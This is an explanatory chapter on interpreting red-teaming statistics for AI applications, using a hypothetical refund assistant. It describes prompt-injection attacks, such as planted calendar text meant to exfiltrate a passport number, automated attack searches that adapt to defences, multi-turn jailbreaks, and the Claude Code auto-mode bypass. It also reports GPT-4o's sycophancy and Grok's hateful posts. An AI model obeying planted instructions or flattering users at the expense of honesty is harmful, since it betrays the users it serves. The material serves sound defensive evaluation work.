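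A more basic objection is that there may be no fixed total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computation that no general method can list every vulnerability in a program, and that the supply is in practice unlimited. Spring therefore recommends investing in fast repairs and in systems that can withstand failures. A company can still use the overlap to estimate how many weaknesses similar searches would be likely to find, but the estimate of 20 unseen weaknesses is only a reason to keep looking. An estimate of zero would show that the two methods were finding the same weaknesses, and there could still be others that neither could find.

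### Reporting the results separately

A combined list of weaknesses is useful to the developers, whoever found each one. A combined success rate is misleading, because it depends on how many attempts each side happened to make. Suppose the company gets these results from two later rounds:

| | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| Human testing | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
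| Pooled | 110 of 5,050 (2.2%) | 20 of 600 (3.3%) |

Both success rates fell, but the pooled rate rose by half because people made a larger share of the attempts in round three. A manager who saw only the bottom row would think the fixes had made the assistant easier to attack.

Crucible's overall rate of 2% per attempt has a similar weakness. One user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total. A single very hard challenge received 55,201 attempts, of which 0.03% succeeded. Without that challenge, the overall rate would have been about 2.6%.

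Human success rates need careful interpretation even when they are reported separately. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard, and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The organisers rewarded the shortest successful attack, so participants had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of one that already worked. The mix of participants may also have differed. A count of scenarios broken would have been less sensitive to repeated submissions.

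The judges may also differ, since a program reads the payment records for most automated attacks while people grade many of the human conversations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends checking the judges separately for each attack method.

The company could report the two kinds of testing side by side:

| | Automated attacks | Human testing |
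|---|---|---|
| Effort | Algorithm, attempts per scenario and computing cost | Number of testers, their experience, hours and instructions |
| Success | Rate per attempt and within ten attempts, by scenario | Scenarios broken, with the number of attempts at each |
| Judging | The program or model used and its error rates | Who graded, and how often they disagreed |
| Weaknesses | Number found, and how many came from human seeds | Number found, and how many the software had already found |

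The report should also give the order in which the attacks were tried. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 170 of the 300 successful extractions involved a language other than English, most often French. The researchers tried French first and used the others only on models that had not yet leaked their secrets, so the result doesn't show that French works best. Similarly, if the travel company's testers receive only the scenarios that software could not break, they may succeed less often than the software did, even if they are better attackers.

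## What a low attack success rate does and does not show

Between rounds two and three, the success rate of automated attacks on the refund assistant fell from 2% to 1%. The product owner would like to tell the board that the assistant is safer. That conclusion depends on six premises:

1. Both rounds measured the same quantity.
2. The judge made the same errors, equally often, in both rounds.
3. The attackers adapted to the new defences.
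4. The tested attacks resemble those that real attackers will use.
5. Every successful attack does the same amount of harm.
6. The assistant still does its job.

### The same quantity and the same judge

The fall from 2% to 1% could be luck. In round three, only five of 500 automated attempts succeeded. If the true rate had stayed at 2%, five or fewer would still have succeeded about 7% of the time, and clustering makes this more likely. The scenarios or the number of tries may also have changed between rounds.

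To check, the company can keep a copy of the old version and attack it alongside the new one, with the same scenarios, attackers and budget. If the old version now also has a 1% attack success rate, the drop came from a change in the test rather than in the assistant.

The judge's errors may also differ between versions, so each version needs its own labelled sample. Suppose the update lets the assistant pay refunds as travel vouchers, but the judging program still checks only card payments. The measured rate would fall even if customers cheated as successfully as before.

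### Gemini's defences under adaptive attack

Replaying old attacks can make a fix look better than it is, because real attackers will change an attack when they notice it has stopped working. In 2025, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the size of this effect by testing eight defences on Gemini 2.0, now an old model.

In each test, the user asked Gemini to summarise a calendar event containing text planted to make Gemini pass on the user's passport number. Three automated methods, TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, generated the planted text. In Actor-Critic, one model wrote attacks and another suggested improvements. Beam Search added random strings and kept those that made the harmful action more likely.

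For the static test, the researchers developed attacks against Gemini without a defence, then switched the defence on and replayed them. For the adaptive test, they developed the attacks with the defence already on. The rates below are for the most successful of the three methods and give the share of test conversations in which its best planted text worked.

| Defence | How it works | Static | Adaptive |
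|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Describes prompt injection in the prompt and gives examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the retrieved text and tells Gemini not to trust instructions in it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
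| Perplexity filter | Blocks text with unlikely sequences of words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether it is responding to an attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Has another model check whether Gemini is obeying the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Has another model check whether Gemini's action fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

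Some defences looked much better when tested against a single static method. Beam Search's success rate against spotlighting rose from 13.0% with replayed old attacks to 64.8% when it could adapt, and Actor-Critic's rose from 18.0% to 82.4%. TAP's replayed attacks already succeeded 75.2% of the time, so a team that included TAP would have seen, even without adaptive attacks, that spotlighting was weak.

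Two defences had lower attack success rates under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones. The lower rates don't make these defences stronger, because an attacker can still use the non-adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defences gave the search methods poor feedback, so the searches got stuck. One of the two, the retrieved-data classifier, has an attack success rate of at least 68.2%, but a company that ran only the adaptive test would have reported 14.8%. Testers should run both kinds of attack and report the higher rate.

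Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. The researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then let the three methods adapt to the new model.

| Method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
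| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training lowered the average attack success rate across the six tests from 89% to 42%. But attackers can choose their method, and one who chose TAP could still get the passport number through the calendar almost every time. A team that tested only with Beam Search would have reported a fall from 98.6% to zero in the same scenario.

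The 1,799 replayed prompts covered different tools from those in the adaptive tests, so the difference between 18% and 42% isn't due to adaptation alone. Shi and colleagues still conclude that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at the static test. Nasr and colleagues later found the same problem in most of the 12 published defences they attacked.

Combining defences worked better than the warning alone. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for the warning alone on Gemini 2.0.

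To support the premise about adaptation, the travel company should tell its attackers what changed and give them at least as many tries as before. It should also run the same attackers against a version without the fix. If they fail there too, their failure against the fixed version is little evidence that the fix works.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Even attackers who adapt can test only the scenarios they are given. A dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how those scenarios can miss a weakness.

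Claude Code used to ask its users to approve potentially risky actions. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most individual and team subscribers would get this mode by default from 14 August. Part of the evidence was a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, using 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The results for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same.

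On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that ran an attacker's code on the user's computer. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports success rates of 60% to 80% for three variants, each tried five times. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four, for a total of ten successes in 15 runs. That is a small sample, but even the low end of a rough 95% interval, 42% to 85%, is far from zero.

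Both results can be correct. By the rule of three, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% of attempts or 4% of scenarios, so the application could be vulnerable in up to one in 25 scenarios of this kind.

Suppose 1% of all possible scenarios are weak, and attacks on those work two-thirds of the time. A random sample of 72 would contain no weak scenario about 49% of the time (0.99⁷²), so it would not be surprising to see no successful attacks. Someone who searched for and found a weak scenario would still succeed in most runs. The average success rate over all scenarios would be 0.7%, which is above the 0.4% bound but well below the 4% bound.

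Even the 4% bound applies only to scenarios like those in the test, and Rehberger's attack may be of a different kind. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. If so, Trajectory Labs could have run thousands more prompt injections without finding the attack.

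The commissioned test was also static, with attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Rehberger designed his for Opus 5 in auto mode. Against the newest Claude models without any extra safeguards, the commissioned attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. There was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

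The Decoder reports that in another test, using Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 3.7% without these safeguards and 0% with them.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no guarantee of security. The original announcement had also warned that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Rehberger's attack doesn't disprove Anthropic's main claim, that auto mode is safer than the approvals people usually give. But it does show that hostile web pages were still dangerous despite the "0 of 720" result.

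When the announcement appeared, Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation and described another kind of attack that he doubted auto mode could stop, in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The best evidence for the premise about resemblance comes from independent testers who choose their own scenarios, though attacks seen in real use also help. Neither can rule out a new kind of attack, which is why Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access. For the travel company, the equivalent is a refund tool that pays only the card used for the booking.

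### One refund and ten rude replies

An attack success rate counts every success equally, however much harm it does. Suppose 1% of attacks on the refund assistant end in a wrongful $200 refund and another 10% end in a rude reply that a customer provoked. Over 1,000 attacks, the company would lose $2,000 to 10 wrongful refunds. The 100 rude replies would have to cost it $20 each to do as much damage.

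Now suppose an update halves the rate of rude replies but doubles the rate of wrongful refunds. The company puts the cost of a rude reply at $5, the value of the voucher it sends as an apology.

| Per 1,000 attacks | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds | 10 | 20 |
| Rude replies | 100 | 50 |
| Attack success rate | 11% | 7% |
| Cost of refunds | $2,000 | $4,000 |
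| Cost of rude replies | $500 | $250 |
| Total cost | $2,500 | $4,250 |

The success rate has fallen by more than a third, while the expected loss has risen by 70%.

This result depends heavily on the $5. If one rude reply in 1,000 became a news story that cost the company $50,000 in lost bookings, the average cost of every rude reply would rise by $50. The update would then lower the total from $7,500 to $6,750 and look like an improvement. Because the company can't know the chance of such a story with much precision, it should report the two rates separately and show the weights next to any combined figure, where the people making the decision can change them.

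A severity scale ranks harms without assigning each a dollar value. In its study of real Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used a model to grade harm from 0 (easy to undo) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Among sessions flagged by a safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference held at every severity level, so it didn't depend on the choice of 7 as the threshold. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing different work.

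The travel company also needs to know how often customers try each attack outside the test. At a 1% success rate, the company loses $2,000 on average if 1,000 customers try to cheat, and $20 if ten do. Red teaming can estimate the chance that an attack works, but the company has to get the number of attempts from its records of real conversations.

### Whether the application still works

A defence can reduce successful attacks by making a product less useful. The Gemini warning, for example, was an instruction to the model not to reveal the user's private information, but a traveller may want an assistant to send their passport number to a hotel. Shi and colleagues note that the warning might therefore be hard to use in a real product.

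Even a low rate of blocking harmless text can matter a lot, because honest use is much more common than attack. The researchers set the perplexity filter to block 1% of harmless text, a rate they considered high. If the refund assistant received 1,000 honest emails for every hostile one, the filter would block ten honest emails for each attack it had a chance to catch.

A defence can also prevent a model from stopping an attack. Willison reports that in a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected that malicious code was running and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

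The ordinary tasks the company runs after each fix should therefore include honest requests that look suspicious, such as one from a customer whose card really has expired. The report should give the completion rate beside the attack success rate. A general quality score is less useful. Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard after its security training, which is reassuring about its overall ability. But users of that leaderboard compare chatbot answers, so their votes don't show whether an agent still sends the emails it should.

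### What the rate does support

One verified success proves that a weakness exists. Rehberger didn't need 720 runs to show that someone could get past auto mode, and his sample size affects only the estimate of how often the attack works. Similarly, a developer can act on a single wrongful refund without waiting for a precise rate. Failed attacks never give equally strong evidence that a weakness is absent.

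A rate measured under a fixed protocol can also reveal a regression, where something that used to work no longer does. Static attacks suit this purpose well. If old attacks succeeded 2% of the time against last month's version and succeed 10% of the time against today's, the company can see that something has broken, whether or not those attacks resemble future ones.

The overall rate can still hide regressions, so the company should compare results attack by attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested the classifier again on held-out attacks, which it had not shared. The classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets, the miss rate fell from 12%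 to 7%.

If the classifier had originally missed 12% of the held-out set as well, the new version would stop 60 more attacks out of every 1,000 and let through about 18 that the old one had stopped. That is an improvement overall, but a company worried about one of those 18 attacks would want to know that the new version misses it.

Finally, attack success rates can be compared when they are measured under the same conditions. Trajectory Labs also ran its 72 scenarios on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the agent had full access and 5.83% when Codex reviewed its actions automatically. The model and attacks were the same, so this is fairly good evidence that the review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of the review feature shortly before Anthropic published the result,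 so the 5.83% may already have been out of date.

Anthropic used the same principle to compare auto mode with people. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. People may take less care in a paid study than with their own files, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap. Auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, but the comparison is useful because the company was choosing between two imperfect ways of reviewing actions.

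### Effort to first success

A success rate doesn't measure how much effort an attack took. Effort to first success is the number of attempts, hours or dollars an attacker needs before one attack works. This measure can add a lot to the success rate because real attackers learn from their failures. If every attempt instead had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the average number of attempts needed would be 1/*p*, which can be calculated from the rate alone.

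Suppose the company runs its automated attacker five times against the old refund assistant and five times against the new one. Each run starts from scratch and stops at 100 attempts.

| | Attempts until the first success | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 | 8 |
| New version | 30, 45, 70, more than 100, more than 100 | 70 |

The two unfinished runs have to stay in the table. They are the defence's best results, so dropping them would lower the new version's median to 45 and make the defence look weaker. Counting them as exactly 100 would make the mean too low. The median avoids this problem as long as more than half the runs succeed.

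Even this small test is informative. All five runs against the old version needed fewer attempts than any run against the new one. If the update had made no difference, the chance of this result would be one in 252. Three of the old runs also succeeded within the ten attempts the threat model allows, while none of the new ones did.

Shi and colleagues recorded a similar measure, the number of queries their methods made while developing the best attack. For TAP in the calendar scenario, this was 4,320 on Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 on Gemini 2.5, so the newer model was no harder to attack by this measure. Each figure comes from a single search, so the drop may be chance. Some successful attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop, and the same text could then work on many users.

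The travel company should compare such costs with what an attacker stands to gain. Spending $10 to obtain one $200 refund is profitable, and a second refund may cost the attacker almost nothing. A defence that raised the cost to $5,000 would deter someone who could collect only a few refunds before staff noticed, but not someone who could collect hundreds.

Effort also depends on the attacker's skill and tools. It falls when better automated attackers appear, and to nearly zero once somebody publishes a working attack. The company therefore shouldn't treat last year's figure as a lasting property of the assistant.

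### The charge of security theater

Some critics doubt that red teaming, as companies report it, supports any claims about safety. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

A review of six red-teaming exercises, including OpenAI's work on GPT-4 and the public contest at DEF CON, and 104 research papers found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a report should contain. Only three of the six exercises resulted in published, specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its costs. Companies often described their fixes too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a model being withheld.

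The papers also concentrated on harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Sixty-nine of the 104 dealt only with harms of this kind, while 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data. A low success rate for the first kind gives a company little evidence about its risk of the second.

Feffer and colleagues fear that red teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company says it tested a product but leaves out what it found or fixed. An attack success rate makes this easier, because "below 1%" sounds precise even when nobody outside the company knows how hard the attackers tried.

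Their criticism is narrower than the phrase "security theater" suggests. In all six exercises, red teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want it to continue alongside audits and other evaluations. They relied on public information, so companies may have done more than is publicly known.

Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and respond with cases from more than 100 products, including flaws that tests of the model alone would have missed. These cases are good evidence that red teaming finds flaws, but they don't answer the complaint about reassurance, because a list of discovered flaws doesn't show how many remain or how much safer the products became.

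Majumdar and colleagues partly agree with the critics, since they themselves consider red teaming only a small part of a larger set of tools. They object that red teams look too little beyond the model, and a lower attack success rate for the model would not address that objection.

Some later reports meet more of the critics' demands. Google published adaptive attacks that still beat its retrained model 94.6% of the time, even though the result wasn't reassuring. Apollo's second test used attacks that Anthropic couldn't train against, and Anthropic disclosed the new misses as well as the improvement. But companies still chose what to test and what to publish, so readers have to trust that they didn't withhold less flattering results.

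Feffer and colleagues ask every report to include at least the resources spent, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the company did about the findings, and which other evaluations it carried out. For the refund assistant, that would mean publishing the attackers' hours and computing budget with the 1% attack success rate, along with the fixes and the assistant's results on ordinary tasks.

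None of the six exercises stopped a release, which is harder to interpret. A company can reasonably launch a product after fixing what its testers find. But if no result could have delayed the launch, the test did not help the company decide whether the product was ready. Feffer and colleagues suggest agreeing on an acceptable level of risk before testing starts. For instance, the travel company could decide that any payment to a stranger's card will delay the next release until the developers have fixed the cause. It could also give someone outside the product team the authority to enforce this.

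## When a change justifies testing again

A month after round three, the supplier announces that it will retire the model behind the refund assistant. A manager wants friendlier replies, and the finance department wants to raise the $200 ceiling. For each change, the travel company has to decide whether its test results still apply.

A red-teaming result describes one configuration: the model, prompts, filters, tools and permissions that the testers attacked. Changing any of these gives a reason to test again, because the earlier result becomes weaker evidence, to a degree that depends on what changed. Small changes have sometimes had large effects, so testers can't assume that results still hold after a small edit.

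The amount of retesting should be in proportion to how much a change affects the route from the attacker's text to the harm, not to the number of lines edited. The system prompt is part of the model's input during every attack, so adding one sentence to it could affect every result. Redesigning the home page would not affect any results if the page is never part of the assistant's input.

Running a full campaign after every change is impractical because new emails arrive every hour, developers edit prompts every week, and human testing is slow. It is also unnecessary, because a change weakens only the results that depended on the changed part. If testers have called the refund tool directly and confirmed that it rejects strangers' cards, that result still holds after a change of model. The company can collect small edits into a monthly release and test them together.

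The harder part of the objection is that someone has to predict which results a change will affect, and developers have predicted this badly. The company therefore needs at least one test that is easy enough to run after every change, including changes that look harmless.

### Changed settings

For the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers. Each model faced 2,006 single-turn attacks (a single message) and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to refusals. They counted xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as two of the 15 models, once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on.

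| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |

Switching on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok by about half. Chance can't explain the difference, because even if each of the roughly 97 conversations per model counted as a single attempt, the margin of error on either rate would be no more than about 10 percentage points. A company that tested Grok with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money could have doubled that success rate without changing a prompt or a tool.

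Single-turn and multi-turn tests also ranked the models differently. Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning had almost the same single-turn attack success rate, but in longer conversations Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest. A retest that used only single messages would have missed this difference.

The two tests used different attacks, so the gap between a model's two rates doesn't isolate the effect of longer conversations. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that make payments, suggests this effect can come from very few techniques. At its middle difficulty levels, with only the model to prevent forbidden transfers, one category of attacks, mostly forged receipts, succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. In the other five categories combined, successes rose only from 9 to 18, out of more than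 30,000 attempts of each kind. The travel company should therefore break down its multi-turn results by technique before deciding which conversations to repeat after a change.

Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, because it sells AI security products and its summary of the study mentions one of them, AI Defense. That interest doesn't explain the difference between two settings of one model under the same attacks. A bigger limitation is that the study tested models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

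Conley and Chang propose three rules for companies that deploy models. A company would publish success rates by attack strategy with every release. It would consider holding a release for review if the rate rose by more than 3 percentage points for any of the three most successful attack procedures or types of content. It would also review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, had a gap that large.

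The 3-point threshold needs adjusting before anyone else uses it. Conley and Chang chose it because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-turn rate, 2.11 points. But that margin applies to one rate measured on all 2,006 prompts, while the rule compares two rates, each measured on only some of them. If a procedure had 200 prompts and a 30% success rate, and testers drew new prompts each time, an unchanged model would appear to get worse by more than 3 points about a quarter of the time. For the refund assistant, the threshold would be too lax, because the attack success rate could rise from 2% to 5%, exactly 3 points, without triggering a review.

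### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a company's own examples. The travel company might fine-tune its model on old chats so that the assistant sounds more like its staff. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that even harmless examples could weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful ones did. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that as few as ten harmful examples could push the attack success rate above 90% while the model kept its general abilities. Because those abilities were intact, ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the damage.

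Later studies found the same effect with other data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates on Llama 2 and Mistral, both older open-weight models, after fine-tuning on maths problems, sentiment classification or code. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take audio, where the damage depends on the audio encoder.

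*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a Llama 3.1 model that was given safety training until none of the attacks in a standard set of harmful requests succeeded. The model was then fine-tuned on harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers.

| Harmless examples used in fine-tuning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 100 | 66.96% |
| 5,000 | 67.88% |

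The first 100 examples caused almost all the damage, and increasing the number to 5,000 added less than one percentage point. It would have been a serious mistake for a developer to skip the safety tests because 100 examples were "only a trial".

The researchers did the safety training themselves, so a commercial model with more extensive training might hold up better. *GradShield* (2026) also notes that measured safety depends heavily on seemingly minor choices in the evaluation. These studies mostly count answers to harmful requests, so they don't show how many more forbidden refunds a fine-tuned assistant would pay. But they show that a small amount of harmless training can make old results worthless, which is enough to justify new attacks after any fine-tuning.

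### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that OpenAI had to withdraw even though it had passed its tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept the flattery in check. The travel company should therefore test a release as a whole, even if its developers have tested every change in it.

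Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, so no metric supported the testers' concern. It launched the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

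User approval was a particularly poor measure here because people often enjoy flattery. A larger trial might have made people even more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems on testers' judgement alone, even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the old version of the model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. This safety failure happened in ordinary use, without an attack, but it is relevant to red teaming because a more sycophantic model may also comply more readily with a dishonest customer's requests. A regression set built from hostile emails would not test for that.

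### Grok in July 2025

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that on 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without provocation. Its developer, xAI, traced the problem to a change in the surrounding software rather than in the language model.

According to xAI's statement, *Update on where has @grok been* (2025), the change accidentally added old instructions to the model's input. xAI removed and varied these instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, Grok tended to join in when a thread already contained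 hate speech. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

xAI describes a standard procedure in which it tests each new language model, connects the model to the bot, and red teams the combination, including its prompt and tools. The statement doesn't specify whether the July change went through that procedure. Testing the model alone could not have caught the problem, because the model had not changed. After removing the instructions, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, much as the travel company would replay its regression set. It also added new checks before release.

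This is xAI's own account, and outsiders would find it hard to verify. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Grok also received a new instruction that week to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. When several changes are made in quick succession, only a company that records each one and can rerun earlier versions can tell which caused a failure.

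### What counts as a material change

A change is material if it could alter the application's behaviour under attack enough to make earlier test results unreliable. Developers can't measure that effect before they test, so they need questions they can answer from the description of the change.

| Question | Example for the refund assistant | Results it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Can the assistant do something new, or more of something? | It can change bookings as well as refund them | Scenarios in which attackers fooled the model but could do no harm |
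| Can new text reach the model? | It starts reading email attachments | Tests of hostile content, because the outsider has another way in |
| Is the model different? | A new version, fine-tuning or a changed reasoning setting | Everything that relied on the model's judgement |
| Have prompts or filters changed? | A line asks for friendlier replies | Attacks that the old wording or filter stopped |
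| Can new people use it, or use it for something new? | The company opens it to travel agents | Scenarios based on an ordinary customer with one booking |

A "yes" to any of the questions makes the change material. Someone should ask the questions about the whole release as well as about each edit in it, given what happened with GPT-4o.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists changes to human oversight, along with changes to models, tools and safeguards, among those that can alter an AI system's risk. In the refund assistant's threat model, a customer gets ten conversations because staff then review the account. If the company stopped these reviews, customers would get more tries even though the software hadn't changed.

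Changes in connected systems can matter too. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how sensitively to monitor them afterwards. A routine update to the first system could make the second perform worse, even if the second had not changed. Similarly, if the travel company's booking system began to include customers' free-text notes in its records, the assistant would have a new source of untrusted text.

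### Triggers outside the application

Results also go out of date even if the company changes nothing. A new class of attack can make an old attack success rate too optimistic, as Rehberger's attack on Claude Code did for anyone who relied on the 720 failed attempts. When one appears, the company should test it against its own assistant rather than wait for the next release. A real attack on the assistant or a similar product is an equally good reason to test again.

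Suppliers can change a model without telling their customers. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. If a supplier offers fixed model versions, a customer can choose one and decide when to move to the next. Otherwise, the customer can run a small set of attacks every day and watch for unusual results.

Attacks that work about half the time are the most useful for this, because their success rate can move either way. Suppose an email gets the model to call the refund tool in half of all runs, though the card check always blocks the payment. If the company sent the email to a test copy 20 times a day, an unchanged model would call the tool at most once, or at least 19 times, on only about one day in 25,000, so luck would be a very poor explanation for such a result.

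A supplier can retire a fixed model version. Willison (2026) reproduces a notice that xAI would retire several models on 15 May 2026, including both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. A customer who had just paid to move to that model complained of less than two weeks' notice. A company using a supplier's model therefore needs a retest it can complete within two weeks, and it has to run any comparison with the old model before the supplier turns that model off.

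### Rules in law and industry

Regulators of other products faced the same question before AI applications existed. Three sets of rules link new checks to changes, and they differ mainly in how they treat changes planned in advance.

| | EU AI Act | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk AI systems | Medical devices that use AI | Systems that handle payment card data |
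| Trigger | A "substantial modification" | A significant change outside an authorised plan | A significant change, and at least every 12 months |
| Required check | New conformity assessment | New submission to the FDA | New penetration test |
| Planned changes | Exempt if the first assessment covered them | Exempt if they follow the plan | Not exempt |

The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, a change of operating system can qualify. Article 43(4) exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them.

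Schnurr writes that EU product guidance doesn't require companies to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, which supports the answer to the objection about cost. It is less clear what counts as a substantial modification. If a supplier replaces the model inside a recruitment tool, the answer depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated the replacement. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

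The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the leasing industry's association, Leaseurope (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, since the Act reserves that category mainly for regulated products and for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement.

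The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device passes the agreed tests.

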